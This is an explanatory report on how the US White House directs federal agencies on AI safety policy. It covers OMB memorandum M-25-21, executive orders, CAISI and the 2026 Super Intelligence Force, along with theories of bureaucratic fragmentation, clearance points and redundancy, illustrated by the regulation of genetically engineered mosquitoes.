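# Central direction and inter-agency coordination of government AI safety policy

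## Who directs government policy on AI safety, and through whom

AI safety policy is what governments do to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether someone misuses a system or the system acts outside the control of the people running it. Many public bodies share this work, each with its own legal powers, budget and staff. A bank supervisor is concerned with AI in lending, a health department with AI in diagnosis, and an intelligence service with models that can break into computer networks. The president, cabinet or party leadership above them would like them all to follow one policy.

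The *centre of government*, or the centre, means the offices that serve the head of government and direct other bodies. Examples are the White House, the UK Cabinet Office and China's central party commissions. An *agency* is any department, ministry, regulator or service below the centre that has its own duties or powers. The term is deliberately broad, covering both the US Treasury and a regulator with fifty staff.

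In the United States, 94 current AI requirements apply across the government, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. They come from five laws, six executive orders (written instructions from a president to the executive branch) and three memoranda from the White House budget office. Ten groups within the executive branch also have oversight or advisory roles. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) counts 441 federal agencies, of which 28 held AI contracts in 2026, up from 17 in 2022. An agency can use AI without a contract of its own, so the number of users is surely higher. Still, a rule addressed to "every agency" applies to a few heavy users and many agencies that have bought little or no AI.

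### Why the centre needs the agencies

A president who wants an AI model tested often cannot choose freely which agency will test it, because legislatures usually give powers and money to a named agency. Congress put the Department of Commerce in charge of the subsidy programme for semiconductor factories that it set up in 2022. It gave the General Services Administration, which handles federal buildings and purchasing, the job of running a centre of excellence to help the government adopt AI. The White House can press Commerce on how to run its programme, but it generally cannot move the programme to another department without going back to Congress.

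In October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, "super intelligence" being the administration's official term for AI. The president's announcement, which ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) prints in full, gives the Force the task of coordinating the federal effort on AI and has it report to the president and his chief of staff. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the Force's charter has it review risks and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". Those authorities mostly belong to agencies. Congress has not added to them with any law that broadly regulates AI, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence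 chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

The people with the relevant knowledge also work below the centre. The main civilian testers of advanced models work at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department. Bank examiners, some of whom work for a bureau of the Treasury, can go into a bank and ask how it uses a model. The centre could hire its own testers and examiners, but they would not have the legal right to inspect a bank.

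The White House depends in good part on CAISI to learn how dangerous a new model is, but CAISI's knowledge may be limited. An Associated Press report of November 2026, carried at length by La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. CAISI also had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research.

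### One rule, four ideas

Suppose a head of government decides that every department must test an AI system before using it.

*Central direction* means that the centre of government decides what agencies must do and gets them to do it. If the centre issues a rule that half the departments ignore, it has made a decision but provided little direction.

*Formal hierarchy* is a chain of legal authority in which a superior may order, overrule, fund or dismiss a subordinate. For example, when the budget office puts the testing rule in a memorandum, department heads obey because the head of government can remove them and because the budget office can treat next year's funding requests for untested software unfavorably.

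*Informal pressure* is influence on an agency that does not rely on a binding order. For example, the chief of staff might telephone the finance minister to ask why the tax office has not tested its chatbot, or the centre might publish a ranking of departments with the tax office at the bottom. The minister could lawfully ignore either, but will probably act.

*Coordination* means agencies adjusting their actions to one another, whether or not the centre orders it. For example, if the tax office and the welfare ministry are buying the same fraud-detection system, the tax office might test it and the welfare ministry might accept the results. Two officials might arrange this informally, or the memorandum might have required departments to share their tests.

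Hierarchy and pressure are both ways of directing agencies, while coordination is a relation between agencies that can exist without direction. Officials from different agencies can coordinate over lunch with no help from above. Direction can also fail to produce coordination, as when twenty departments follow the centre's orders but waste a lot of money by each testing the same product separately. Hierarchy and pressure are harder to tell apart. A call from the chief of staff carries weight largely because the caller's boss can sack the person who answers, so the same call would probably count for less with a regulator whom the law protects from dismissal.

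The testing rule has a real counterpart in memorandum M-25-21, which the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued in April 2025. It requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before deployment. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* describes this as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect on rights or safety". Agencies had 365 days to document compliance, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, and they must report any waiver to OMB and disclose it publicly.

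Memorandum M-25-21 influences agencies in more than one way. The duty to test is an order from above, and the duty to publish waivers adds pressure through some embarrassment. Much is also left to the agencies' own judgement. The Federation of American Scientists describes the memorandum as a more flexible, agency-driven model than the Biden-era one it replaced. For example, if a benefits office uses software to flag suspicious claims for a caseworker to review, someone must judge whether the flag is a "principal basis" for the decision or just advice. The office knows how its caseworkers behave in practice, while OMB mostly does not and has hundreds of agencies to oversee.

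Informal pressure is harder to observe because it leaves few documents. *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, reports that CAISI officials, who formally answer to the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the arrangement will soften the unit's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it attention and money. The account deserves some caution because it relies on two unnamed former officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the request.

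Outsiders often cannot tell who initiated coordination within government. In November 2026 the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which the attorney general said would "facilitate our partnership" with Clayton (Engadget, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). The department may have been adjusting to a new counterpart or following White House instructions, but both count as coordination.

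### Governing the government, governing the companies

AI safety policy covers two subjects that are often confused. The first is how government itself uses AI, such as whether a benefits office tests its software or whether a ministry may offer the public a chatbot. M-25-21 is a policy of this kind. The second is how government treats companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build *frontier models*, the most capable AI models of their time.

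The centre has more control over how departments use AI than over what companies do. Departments are subordinate to the president, so he can direct most of their use of it without a new law. To bind a company, the government needs a statute or a contract. Without either, it needs the company's consent.

Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 called for binding cybersecurity directives to civilian agencies, but set up only a voluntary process for frontier companies to give the government early access to their models. Eight days after the order, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, issued a binding directive. Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* calls it the clearest enforceable measure for civilian agencies to follow the order. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* stresses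 that, under the order's own terms, it must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance.

In September 2026, six technology companies signed an accord with the president on internal controls and outside audits. Officials and the companies met in December to set dates. According to the White House's account in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The companies committed only to aim for the January date, whereas an agency that misses an OMB deadline must answer to the office that reviews its budget.

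The voluntary arrangements of 2026 result partly from the centre's limited power over companies and partly from this administration's choice not to seek more. The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens by praising the refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". A president with other views could ask Congress for a licensing law, and might get one.

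Rules about which AI models agencies may buy direct the agencies and also bind the companies that sell to them, as a condition of the sale. In July 2025, Trump issued an executive order requiring the models that the government buys to prioritize truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The sums are large enough for companies to care. Denford and colleagues put the potential value of federal AI contracts at $91.8 billion in 2026, up from $4.6 billion two years earlier. But the Defense Department accounts for about $90 billion of AI contract spending, and Commerce is next at $197 million, so any leverage the government has as a customer lies mostly with the Defense Department.

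### The bodies involved

Central offices instruct other parts of government and check the results. In Washington, OMB issues management rules to agencies and reviews their budgets and regulations, which gives agencies more reason to heed it than any other part of the White House. The Office of the National Cyber Director, also in the White House, advises the president on cybersecurity and tries to keep federal cyber policy consistent. Central offices can be hard to study. Officials from OMB and the White House science office declined to meet GAO's auditors for the survey of AI requirements, though the science office sent written comments.

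Line departments each run programmes in one field, under a head appointed by the president or prime minister. The US Treasury looks after the financial system, and the June order also directs it to form a clearinghouse through which government and industry can find and fix software flaws. The Department of Energy runs the national laboratories, which employ nuclear-weapons scientists and house some of the country's largest supercomputers.

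Security services gather intelligence and protect state secrets, and much of what they know stays classified. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems. The president asked the NSA to judge which AI models are dangerously good at breaking into computers because the agency is skilled at this itself.

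Technical institutes make measurements and write standards. CAISI, which tests advanced AI models, was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025 and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in autumn 2026. This report uses the older abbreviation, CAISI. The center can tell a company that a model looks dangerous, but it has no power to stop the model's release.

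The last kind is the independent regulator. The law shields its decisions or its leaders from the government of the day, usually to prevent ministers from deciding cases as favours to friends. Data-protection authorities in Europe work this way. Congress designed the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices and monopolies, along similar lines. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is now one of the four leaders of the president's Super Intelligence Force, so a regulator can be much closer to the centre in practice than its formal status suggests.

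Officials at the centre may also disagree among themselves. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes months of reported argument and several abrupt reversals inside the administration before the June order. The argument was reportedly between officials alarmed by what new models could do to computer networks and officials who wanted nothing resembling regulation. Agencies waiting for direction received none during those months.

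What can the centre of government order its agencies to do? How much does it get without an order, through a phone call or a request for an informal report? And what does the division of powers and knowledge among agencies prevent, even when the leader is determined and everyone below is willing?

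## Fragmentation: overlap, gaps and divided powers

*Fragmentation* is the division of powers, knowledge and resources for one problem among bodies that do not act together. A policy can fail for this reason even when the leader is determined and every agency is willing, because no single body has enough of these to solve the problem. An institute that tests AI models and a ministry that acts on the results the same week have divided the work without fragmenting it, because they act together.

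GAO uses "fragmentation" more broadly, for any case in which more than one agency works in the same broad area of national need, according to Thompson Grants' *GAO Promotes More Federal Efforts To Reduce Fragmentation, Overlap*. That definition covers most of what a large government does. GAO's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), the sixteenth in a yearly series on fragmentation, overlap and duplication, lists 610 open recommendations to Congress and the agencies. It credits action on earlier recommendations with about $774 billion in savings and extra revenue. Sums that large suggest considerable waste, but GAO warns of risks that grow when agencies manage fragmentation badly, which does not rule out fragmentation that works well.

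Specialisation is useful, but it causes problems when nobody combines the specialists' judgements. A government concerned about AI and nuclear weapons, for example, will want physicists to assess some of a model's answers and computer-security staff to assess others, and neither group gains much by learning the other's field.

Legislatures often divide government on purpose through lawful delegation, which gives a named body a task and the power to do it. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration writes workplace safety standards and inspects employers, while a separate commission hears the resulting cases. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, treat this as a division that coordination could damage, since the judge in an employer's case should not have consulted with the inspector.

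Deliberate redundancy means giving two bodies the same job so that one may catch what the other misses. In *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, a paper on military planning, Blanken and Lepore distinguish "true redundancy" from arrangements that resemble it, such as expanded capacity. By that distinction, two laboratories that test the same AI model for the same danger are redundant. If they split a queue of models between them, the government gets more tests, but only one laboratory checks each model.

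### Four forms

*Overlap* means that several bodies have authority to act on the same matter. For example, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission can both bring cases against monopolies, so they have to decide which of them takes each case. Overlap is often smaller than it looks. *The Dimensions of Allocations of Authority*, a book chapter on regulatory design, defines two bodies as overlapping only to the extent that they share both a subject and a function. An agency that writes standards for medical AI therefore hardly overlaps with one that investigates complaints about it, even though they share a subject.

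A *gap* exists where no agency has a duty to act. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen, 2011) sorts jurisdiction by exclusivity (whether one agency or several hold a power) and completeness (whether the agencies' powers together cover the whole field). Gersen calls incomplete coverage "underlap". For example, five federal agencies divided the regulation of American finance by sector, yet some non-bank firms were regulated by none of them.

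The word "must" matters in the definition because agencies sometimes hold powers they would rather not use. Gersen recalls that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) denied having authority over greenhouse gases, in a case it lost at the Supreme Court in 2007. An agency may read its powers narrowly to stay out of a field likely to be controversial. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether two agencies have authority over something new or neither does.

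*Conflict* means bodies act against each other, often while each does its job properly. Along the US border, for example, land agencies manage much of the territory, law-enforcement agencies patrol it, and the Fish and Wildlife Service must protect endangered species that the patrols may disturb.

*Divided powers* means that a single action requires the cooperation of several bodies. For example, a company that wants to run a power line across federal land may need approval from many regulators and land managers, any one of which can stop the project.

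Fixing one form of fragmentation can make another worse. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress tried to stop banks from shopping for the most lenient supervisor. Many experts blamed this practice on overlap, but *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* argues that banks could shop around because each supervisor had exclusive jurisdiction over its banks. By that account, more overlap would have helped, because a lenient supervisor could not have shielded its banks from the others.

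Freeman and Rossi call all these arrangements *shared regulatory space*. They prefer this term to "redundancy" because the agencies involved seldom do exactly the same thing. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which recommends improvements to agency procedure, has adopted the term.

Legislatures keep dividing authority among agencies, and their reasons affect what a president can do about it. Congressional committees want a share of each new programme for the agencies they oversee. Lawmakers who disagree may give a task to two agencies with opposite leanings and expect a compromise. Other divisions are accidental, the result of laws that different Congresses passed decades apart. Lawmakers may welcome a president's efforts to fix these. But if they split a power to protect their own influence or to keep it at some distance from the White House, a president who coordinates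 the agencies undoes a bargain, and Freeman and Rossi expect Congress to resist.

### The expertise-authority gap

Divided powers matter especially for AI when the body that understands a risk is not the one with the power to act on it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a July 2026 analysis of the prospects for US-China talks on AI safety, calls this the *expertise-authority gap*. Its main American example contrasts CAISI, which has the government's deepest expertise in testing frontier models, with security agencies that have far more influence but were not built around such testing.

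Suppose testers at an institute find that a new model can walk an amateur through an attack on a water utility. They can report this to the company and to a department with some power over it. To issue an order, the department must understand the finding well enough to defend the order in court against engineers who know the model better than anyone in government. If a cautious lawyer asks for more tests, the department cannot run them, and the institute cannot compel the company to cooperate. The model may still go on sale even if everyone involved agrees that it is dangerous.

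The law gives each agency a veto over the power line, whereas here it might allow the department to act alone. In practice, though, the department needs the testers' help to know what it should do. A president can order a department to sign a permit the same day, but an order can't make it understand a model that quickly. He could instead send it people who understand the model, or have Congress give the testers some power of their own.

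Asia Society attributes the collapse of a US-China dialogue on AI, which met in Geneva in 2024, primarily to its staffing: generalist diplomats and White House officials ran it, without the support of institutions that had both technical capacity and authority. That gap may well have weakened the talks, but the change of president eight months later could also explain their collapse, since many well-staffed initiatives end when a new president takes office.

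The gap is narrower for nuclear and radiological risks, because the security establishment already has much of the expertise. Since April 2024, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have assessed models from the AI company Anthropic for these risks in a top-secret setting.

### Seventy approvals

The classic argument that division harms policy comes from *Implementation* (1973), by the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky. They studied a federal programme in Oakland, California, that began in 1966 with about $23 million for public works and business loans, in the hope of creating about 3,000 jobs for unemployed residents. Years later it had created few of them. Pressman and Wildavsky found that most of the people involved had supported the programme, but that it depended on a long chain of decisions requiring 70 separate agreements.

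Each agreement was a *clearance point*, a step at which another body must agree before a policy can proceed. If a policy needs all of *n* independent clearances, and each has the same chance *p* of success, the policy's chance of going through is *p*ⁿ.

If each clearance independently has a 95 percent chance of being granted, a policy that needs ten has about a 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰) of getting them all. With fourteen, the chance falls below 50 percent, and with seventy it is about 3 percent. Raising the chance for each clearance to 99 percent helps a great deal, but the chance of getting all seventy is still slightly below 50 percent. A policy can therefore fail even when nearly everybody nearly always says yes, which is uncomfortable for a leader who thinks the main task is to overcome opposition.

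The argument also seems to predict too much failure, since governments do build dams and run censuses, which need many approvals. Bowen (1982), in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox*, answered with more probability theory. Multiplying the chances together is right only under the assumptions above, and people who want a policy to succeed work to break those assumptions. Bowen lists their tactics as persistence, packaging clearances together, bandwagons and policy reduction.

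Persistence is the easiest to quantify. Suppose a policy's sponsor asks a second time whenever a clearance is refused, again with a 95 percent chance of approval. A clearance then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 of the time, or once in 400. The chance of obtaining all seventy clearances rises from 3 percent to about 84 percent.

Packaging means settling many clearances in one decision. If officials combine seventy approvals into ten meetings, each with a 95 percent chance of success, the policy's overall chance of success rises back to about 60 percent. A second try at each meeting raises it to nearly 98 percent.

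A bandwagon makes later approvals depend on earlier ones. If the first ten agencies each have a 95 percent chance of agreeing, and the remaining sixty each have a 99.9 percent chance because they do not want to hold things up, the policy has about a 56 percent chance of clearing all seventy. If the other agencies all simply follow the first, the policy is as likely to pass as if it needed only one clearance.

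Policy reduction means dropping the parts of a proposal that the most resistant agency objects to. This makes some version more likely to be adopted, but it can leave the policy with little substance. The voluntary process in Executive Order 14409 could be an example, though the officials who opposed anything like regulation may have won the argument on what they saw as the merits.

Both sides of this dispute assume their percentages, and modest changes in the assumptions move the answer from 3 percent to 84 percent. In a real case, the outcome depends on why an agency refused. If nobody read the request, asking again will probably work. If the agency's lawyers think the policy is illegal, it will probably refuse again. The centre of government can also do the most good by addressing the reasons for refusal. A chief of staff can make sure that somebody reads the request, bring ten agencies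 together, and tell them which agencies have already agreed.

However, persistence takes time, which the formula for success does not include. Seventy consecutive clearances of three weeks each take four years. Under Executive Order 14409, according to Asia Society, developers may give the government up to 30 days with a model before release. Ten consecutive clearances of three days each would use up all 30 days.

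### When a second agency helps

Landau's *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) treats each additional body as another chance to succeed, rather than another chance to fail as in the clearance argument. It opens with a flight on which the rudder malfunctioned. The pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft, and explained afterwards that designers build such safety factors into every plane. Landau thought public administration had been too quick to cut the same kind of spare capacity out of government.

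His argument borrows a result from the mathematician John von Neumann about building reliable machines from unreliable parts. As Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022) quotes it, "only arithmetic increases in redundancy" are needed for "geometric increases in reliability". If two independent reviewers each miss 10 percent of the faults in an AI system, both will miss the same fault 1 percent of the time (0.10 × 0.10). A third such reviewer reduces that to 0.1 percent. The political scientist Jonathan Bendor makes the same calculation in *Parallel Systems*, a book on redundancy in government that Farnam Street quotes. If each of a car's two separate brake circuits fails one time in ten, both fail one time in a hundred.

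Pressman and Wildavsky multiply chances of success, while Landau multiplies chances of failure. Both calculations are correct, but they apply to different arrangements of agencies. A policy that needs every agency's consent fails if one agency refuses, whereas a search for faults succeeds if one agency finds the fault. Real agencies often work under both arrangements at once. If our two reviewers each have a veto and each wrongly reject 5 percent of sound systems, together they let through 1 percent of the faults but also block almost 10 percent of the sound systems.

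The gains Landau describes depend on failures being independent, and engineers have learned to doubt that they are. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a paper in NASA's archive, points out that redundancy cannot push the risk of total failure below the risk of an event that disables every part at once. Suppose that, out of 100 faults, two reviewers both miss the same four because they use the same test, and each independently misses six of the other 96. Each still misses ten, as before, but together they now miss a little over four on average rather than one. Adding twenty more reviewers with the same test would never bring that number below four. Two agencies that test AI models with the same questions, using access that the same company arranged, could easily be in this position.

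Unlike mechanical parts, agencies may also work less hard when they know they have a backup. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, builds a game-theoretic model in which a political superior chooses how many agents to assign to a task, and the agents choose their own policies or levels of effort. Because all the agents benefit from the work of any one of them, each may leave the work to the others, and several agents can end up doing worse than one.

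Two reviewers can miss more faults than one even if neither is extremely lazy. Suppose that a single reviewer, knowing that everything depends on her, misses 10 percent of faults. If adding a colleague leads both to relax until each misses 40 percent, the pair miss 16 percent. The pair do worse than the single reviewer whenever each misses more than about 32 percent. Freeman and Rossi cite the legal scholar Jason Marisam, who thinks that such abdication is the most common result when Congress gives two agencies the same job.

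Redundancy can still help in Ting's model when the superior and the agents want different things, because a second agent gives the superior another chance of getting the policy she wants. It helps less if even one agent already shares her aims, and she may not need a second agent at all if she can take the job away from one who disappoints her. By this logic, a president who appoints loyal agency heads should have less use for duplicate agencies than a Congress that distrusts those heads.

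Gersen adds that overlap can create useful competition. If a legislature does not settle which of two agencies will have authority over a new field, each has a reason to build expertise in order to claim it. A court that insists on naming one agency in charge can destroy that incentive. But the agencies may also race to act first and issue inconsistent rules, and an agency that dislikes the field can decline to compete. These models show what could happen, and which one fits two particular agencies depends on the people, budgets and laws involved.

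### Three agencies and a mosquito

US regulation of biotechnology has tested all four forms for decades. In June 1986 the White House science office published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, based on the judgement that existing laws would largely suffice for genetically engineered products. The Department of Agriculture would oversee organisms that might harm plants, the EPA would oversee pesticides and certain microbes, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would oversee food and drugs. Current US policy on AI companies also relies mostly on existing powers.

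The division of authority has stopped few ordinary crops. All three agencies review maize that makes its own insecticide. The Department of Agriculture assesses whether the plant could become a pest, the EPA examines the insecticide, and the FDA examines the food. If each independently had a 95 percent chance of approving a crop, the chance of passing all three would be about 86 percent. In practice, engineered varieties have covered around nine-tenths of American maize fields for over a decade. The agencies assess different risks, so if one makes a mistake, the others will probably not notice.

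Products that the old laws were not written for have caused more trouble. In 2011 Scotts, a lawn-care company, presented the Department of Agriculture with a bluegrass engineered to survive weedkiller. Most earlier engineered plants contained some DNA from a plant pest, which gave the department authority to regulate them. Scotts had used none, and the department concluded that its rules did not cover the grass. The other two regulators did not cover it either, because the EPA regulates the weedkiller rather than the grass, and the FDA regulates food. A company could therefore avoid all three regulators by changing the DNA it used in such a plant.

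In January 2021, the Department of Agriculture announced an agreement to take over much of the oversight of genetically modified farm animals from the FDA. An official of the FDA's parent department had signed it, but the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, publicly refused to support it. The administration left office within days, and the FDA kept the work. In 2025 it approved a pig that had been gene-edited to resist a common virus. The parent department's approval was not enough to transfer the work over the FDA's objection, at least with so little time left.

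Oxitec, a British company, altered male *Aedes aegypti*, the mosquito species that spreads dengue and Zika, so that their offspring would die young. It planned to release enough males, which do not bite, to shrink the local population. Oxitec first approached the Department of Agriculture, which decided in 2011 that it had no jurisdiction. The FDA took the case instead, reasoning that the inserted DNA was an animal drug because it changed how the animal's body worked. Under drug law, the FDA considers whether a drug is safe for the animal that receives it, a test poorly suited to DNA designed to kill the animal's offspring.

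In August 2016, with Zika spreading in Miami, the FDA concluded that a field trial of genetically engineered mosquitoes in the Florida Keys would have no significant effect on the environment. Residents of the neighbourhood chosen for the trial voted against it that November, and it did not take place there. Other developers were releasing mosquitoes that carried the bacterium *Wolbachia*, also to shrink mosquito populations, and the EPA was already regulating those. The two agencies were thus regulating products with nearly the same purpose, the FDA as drugs and the EPA as pesticides.

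The White House helped to resolve this. In 2015 it told the three agencies to clarify their roles under the framework, and in October 2017 the FDA issued guidance that transferred responsibility for mosquitoes intended for population control to the EPA. Oxitec then applied to the EPA with a newer strain. The EPA granted an experimental permit in May 2020, state and local authorities also gave their approval, and Oxitec released the first mosquitoes in the Keys in spring 2021.

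About ten years passed between Agriculture's refusal and the first release, but fragmentation did not cause all of that delay. Oxitec changed its insect along the way, the neighbours objected, and any competent regulator would have wanted some time with the first application of its kind. The division of powers clearly added a search for the right agency and a second start with a new one. Both clearance arithmetic and redundancy arithmetic leave out the added time, since they assume that everyone knows from the start who the reviewers are.

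The boundary the FDA drew in 2017 also depends on purpose. The EPA reviews mosquitoes altered to reduce the number of mosquitoes, which count as pesticides, but makers of mosquitoes altered to carry less virus must go to the FDA because those still count as drugs.

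## Formal hierarchy: what a central authority can order

The White House could tell the agencies to clarify who regulated Oxitec's mosquitoes, but it could not itself transfer authority over the mosquitoes to the EPA, because the drug laws gave that authority to the FDA's parent department. In most orders from the centre, a senior official likewise tells an agency official to use a power that Congress gave the agency, and the order can achieve no more than that power allows.

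A US president has six main formal instruments: appointing and removing officials, executive orders, budget review, review of draft regulations, OMB memoranda, and binding cybersecurity directives that one agency issues to the others.

### Hiring and firing

Under the Constitution, the president nominates department heads and other senior officials, and the Senate must confirm them. Congress may let department heads appoint "inferior officers", who work under a confirmed official. A president fills about 4,000 posts in a civilian workforce of roughly two million. Civil-service law protects most of the other employees from dismissal for political reasons.

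A president who is unhappy with CAISI's testers therefore has to work through several layers. He can dismiss the commerce secretary, who can instruct the officials above CAISI. Dismissal works slowly, because a successor needs the Senate's approval or can serve only temporarily, generally for 210 days. The president could have fired Stephen Hahn the day he refused to give up the FDA's oversight of modified farm animals, but a replacement would have had less than two weeks in the job.

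### Executive orders

An executive order must be authorized by the Constitution or a statute. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills to keep them running through a strike. The Supreme Court ruled that neither the Constitution nor Congress had given him that power. A president has clearer authority to direct how agencies conduct their own business, since the Constitution charges the president with seeing that the laws are faithfully executed.

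Orders that bind companies usually need a basis in statute. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. Presidents can issue and revoke such orders without waiting for Congress, and President Trump revoked Biden's on his first day back in office.

### Money and draft rules

Under the Budget and Accounting Act of 1921, agencies request money from Congress through the president. They send their spending requests to OMB each autumn, and OMB replies with the figures it will support and often some policy instructions. After Congress approves the money, OMB releases it in portions, a step called apportionment. An official who spends more than the released amount breaks the law.

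Congress still decides how much agencies receive, and it can restore money that OMB cut from their requests. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits the president's power to withhold money because he dislikes the programme it funds. Some agencies depend little on appropriations. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Treasury bureau that supervises national banks, is funded by fees from those banks, so OMB cannot threaten it with a smaller appropriation.

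The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a part of OMB, reviews draft regulations. Under Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton issued in 1993, agencies send OIRA their significant draft rules, including those likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. OIRA normally has 90 days to review a draft, during which it asks other agencies for comments and may send the draft back.

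OIRA is better at stopping rules than at starting them. It could hold up a rule on AI in lending for months, but if the bank supervisors never draft one, OIRA has nothing to review. The agency that issues a rule must also defend it in court with reasons drawn from the statute and the evidence, and the White House's preference is not a sufficient reason.

### Memoranda and binding directives

OMB memoranda turn a president's general policy into duties with deadlines. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law review article on the Biden and Trump versions, calls them "intermediate instruments" that are needed to convert principles into structures and procedures. Their legal force varies. Some rest only on the president's authority over his subordinates, while Congress has required others by statute.

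A *Binding Operational Directive* is closer to a military command. Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, the secretary of homeland security can use one to order agencies to protect their systems from a known or reasonably suspected threat. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency writes and enforces the directives. A 2017 directive gave civilian agencies 90 days to start removing products made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. Another, in 2021, created a running list of software flaws that attackers were already exploiting, with a deadline for agencies to fix each one, typically two weeks for recent flaws.

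These directives are unusual because they let one agency give orders to others of equal rank. The homeland security secretary has no general authority over the Treasury, but Congress gave the secretary authority on this subject. When the agency followed up Executive Order 14409 with a directive within eight days, it was using a power it had held for years.

The power is also narrow. A directive must concern information security, so the cybersecurity agency could order a department to patch the server on which an AI model runs, but could hardly order it to check whether the model wrongly rejects disabled applicants. The power does not legally extend to national security systems or to the systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and OMB can revise or repeal a directive that conflicts with its own policies.

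### From the president to a benefits office

That kind of check falls under M-25-21, which OMB titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The memorandum followed from Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, which President Trump signed on 23 January 2025. The order gave OMB 60 days to revise the Biden administration's two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. OMB took 70 days, issuing M-25-21 on 3 April to replace the memorandum on use.

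The memorandum's authority also comes from Congress. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue a memorandum of this kind, and the Advancing American AI Act requires agencies to keep inventories of their AI. Both laws define "agency" to include the independent regulators, so the memorandum covers them even though an earlier Trump order on government AI did not. The laws also make the memorandum harder to abolish, because OMB would still have statutory duties if a future president revoked Executive Order 14179.

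Congress did not have to vote when the memorandum's contents changed, because the same 2020 law supported both the Biden version and its replacement.

The deadlines were counted from 3 April 2025. "Large agencies" here means the 24 listed in the Chief Financial Officers Act, including all the cabinet departments.

| Deadline | Duty | Who must do it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June 2025 | Name a Chief AI Officer | Every agency |
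| 2 July 2025 | Convene an AI governance board | Large agencies |
| 30 September 2025 | Publish a strategy for removing barriers to AI use | Large agencies, except Defense |
| 30 September 2025, then every two years until 2036 | Send OMB a compliance plan and publish it | Every agency |
| 29 December 2025 | Update internal policies and write one on generative AI | Every agency |
| 3 April 2026 | Document the minimum practices for high-impact AI | Every agency outside the intelligence community |

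Much of the responsibility falls to the Chief AI Officer, who advises the agency head, keeps the inventory and oversees compliance. A large agency must appoint a senior executive to the post, while a small one may appoint someone at Grade 14, an upper-middle civil service rank. An agency's compliance plan describes how it will meet the memorandum's requirements. An agency that neither uses AI nor expects to can instead file a statement saying so.

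The benefits office described earlier uses software to flag suspicious claims for a caseworker. M-25-21 lists fifteen groups of uses that it presumes to be high-impact, including detecting fraud in government services. If the office decides that the flag is only advice, an official must put that conclusion in writing and notify the Chief AI Officer, who can overrule it at any time. Under OMB's rules, a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so the caseworker's involvement does not settle the question.

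If the software counts as high-impact, seven minimum practices apply. The office must test the software before use. If the vendor will not show its code, the office can submit sample claims and study the results. The office must also write an impact assessment covering the software's purpose, the quality of its data and its likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the software reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk.

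The other five practices mostly apply afterwards. The office must monitor the software, train the caseworkers, provide suitable human oversight, give claimants a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate, and take feedback from users and the public. Small pilots are exempt if the Chief AI Officer certifies them and the office follows the practices where it can.

The Chief AI Officer may also waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate the decision, must renew it every year, and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency also publishes a summary. OMB does not need to approve the waiver in advance.

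An agency must safely stop using a high-impact system that fails to meet the practices, unless it has a waiver. This is the strongest command in M-25-21, and the agency has to enforce it against itself. The memorandum sets no penalty and creates no rights for the public, so a claimant whom the software wrongly flagged could not sue under it. OMB can ask for the records, but beyond that the centre can only make its usual threats to cut a budget or dismiss an official.

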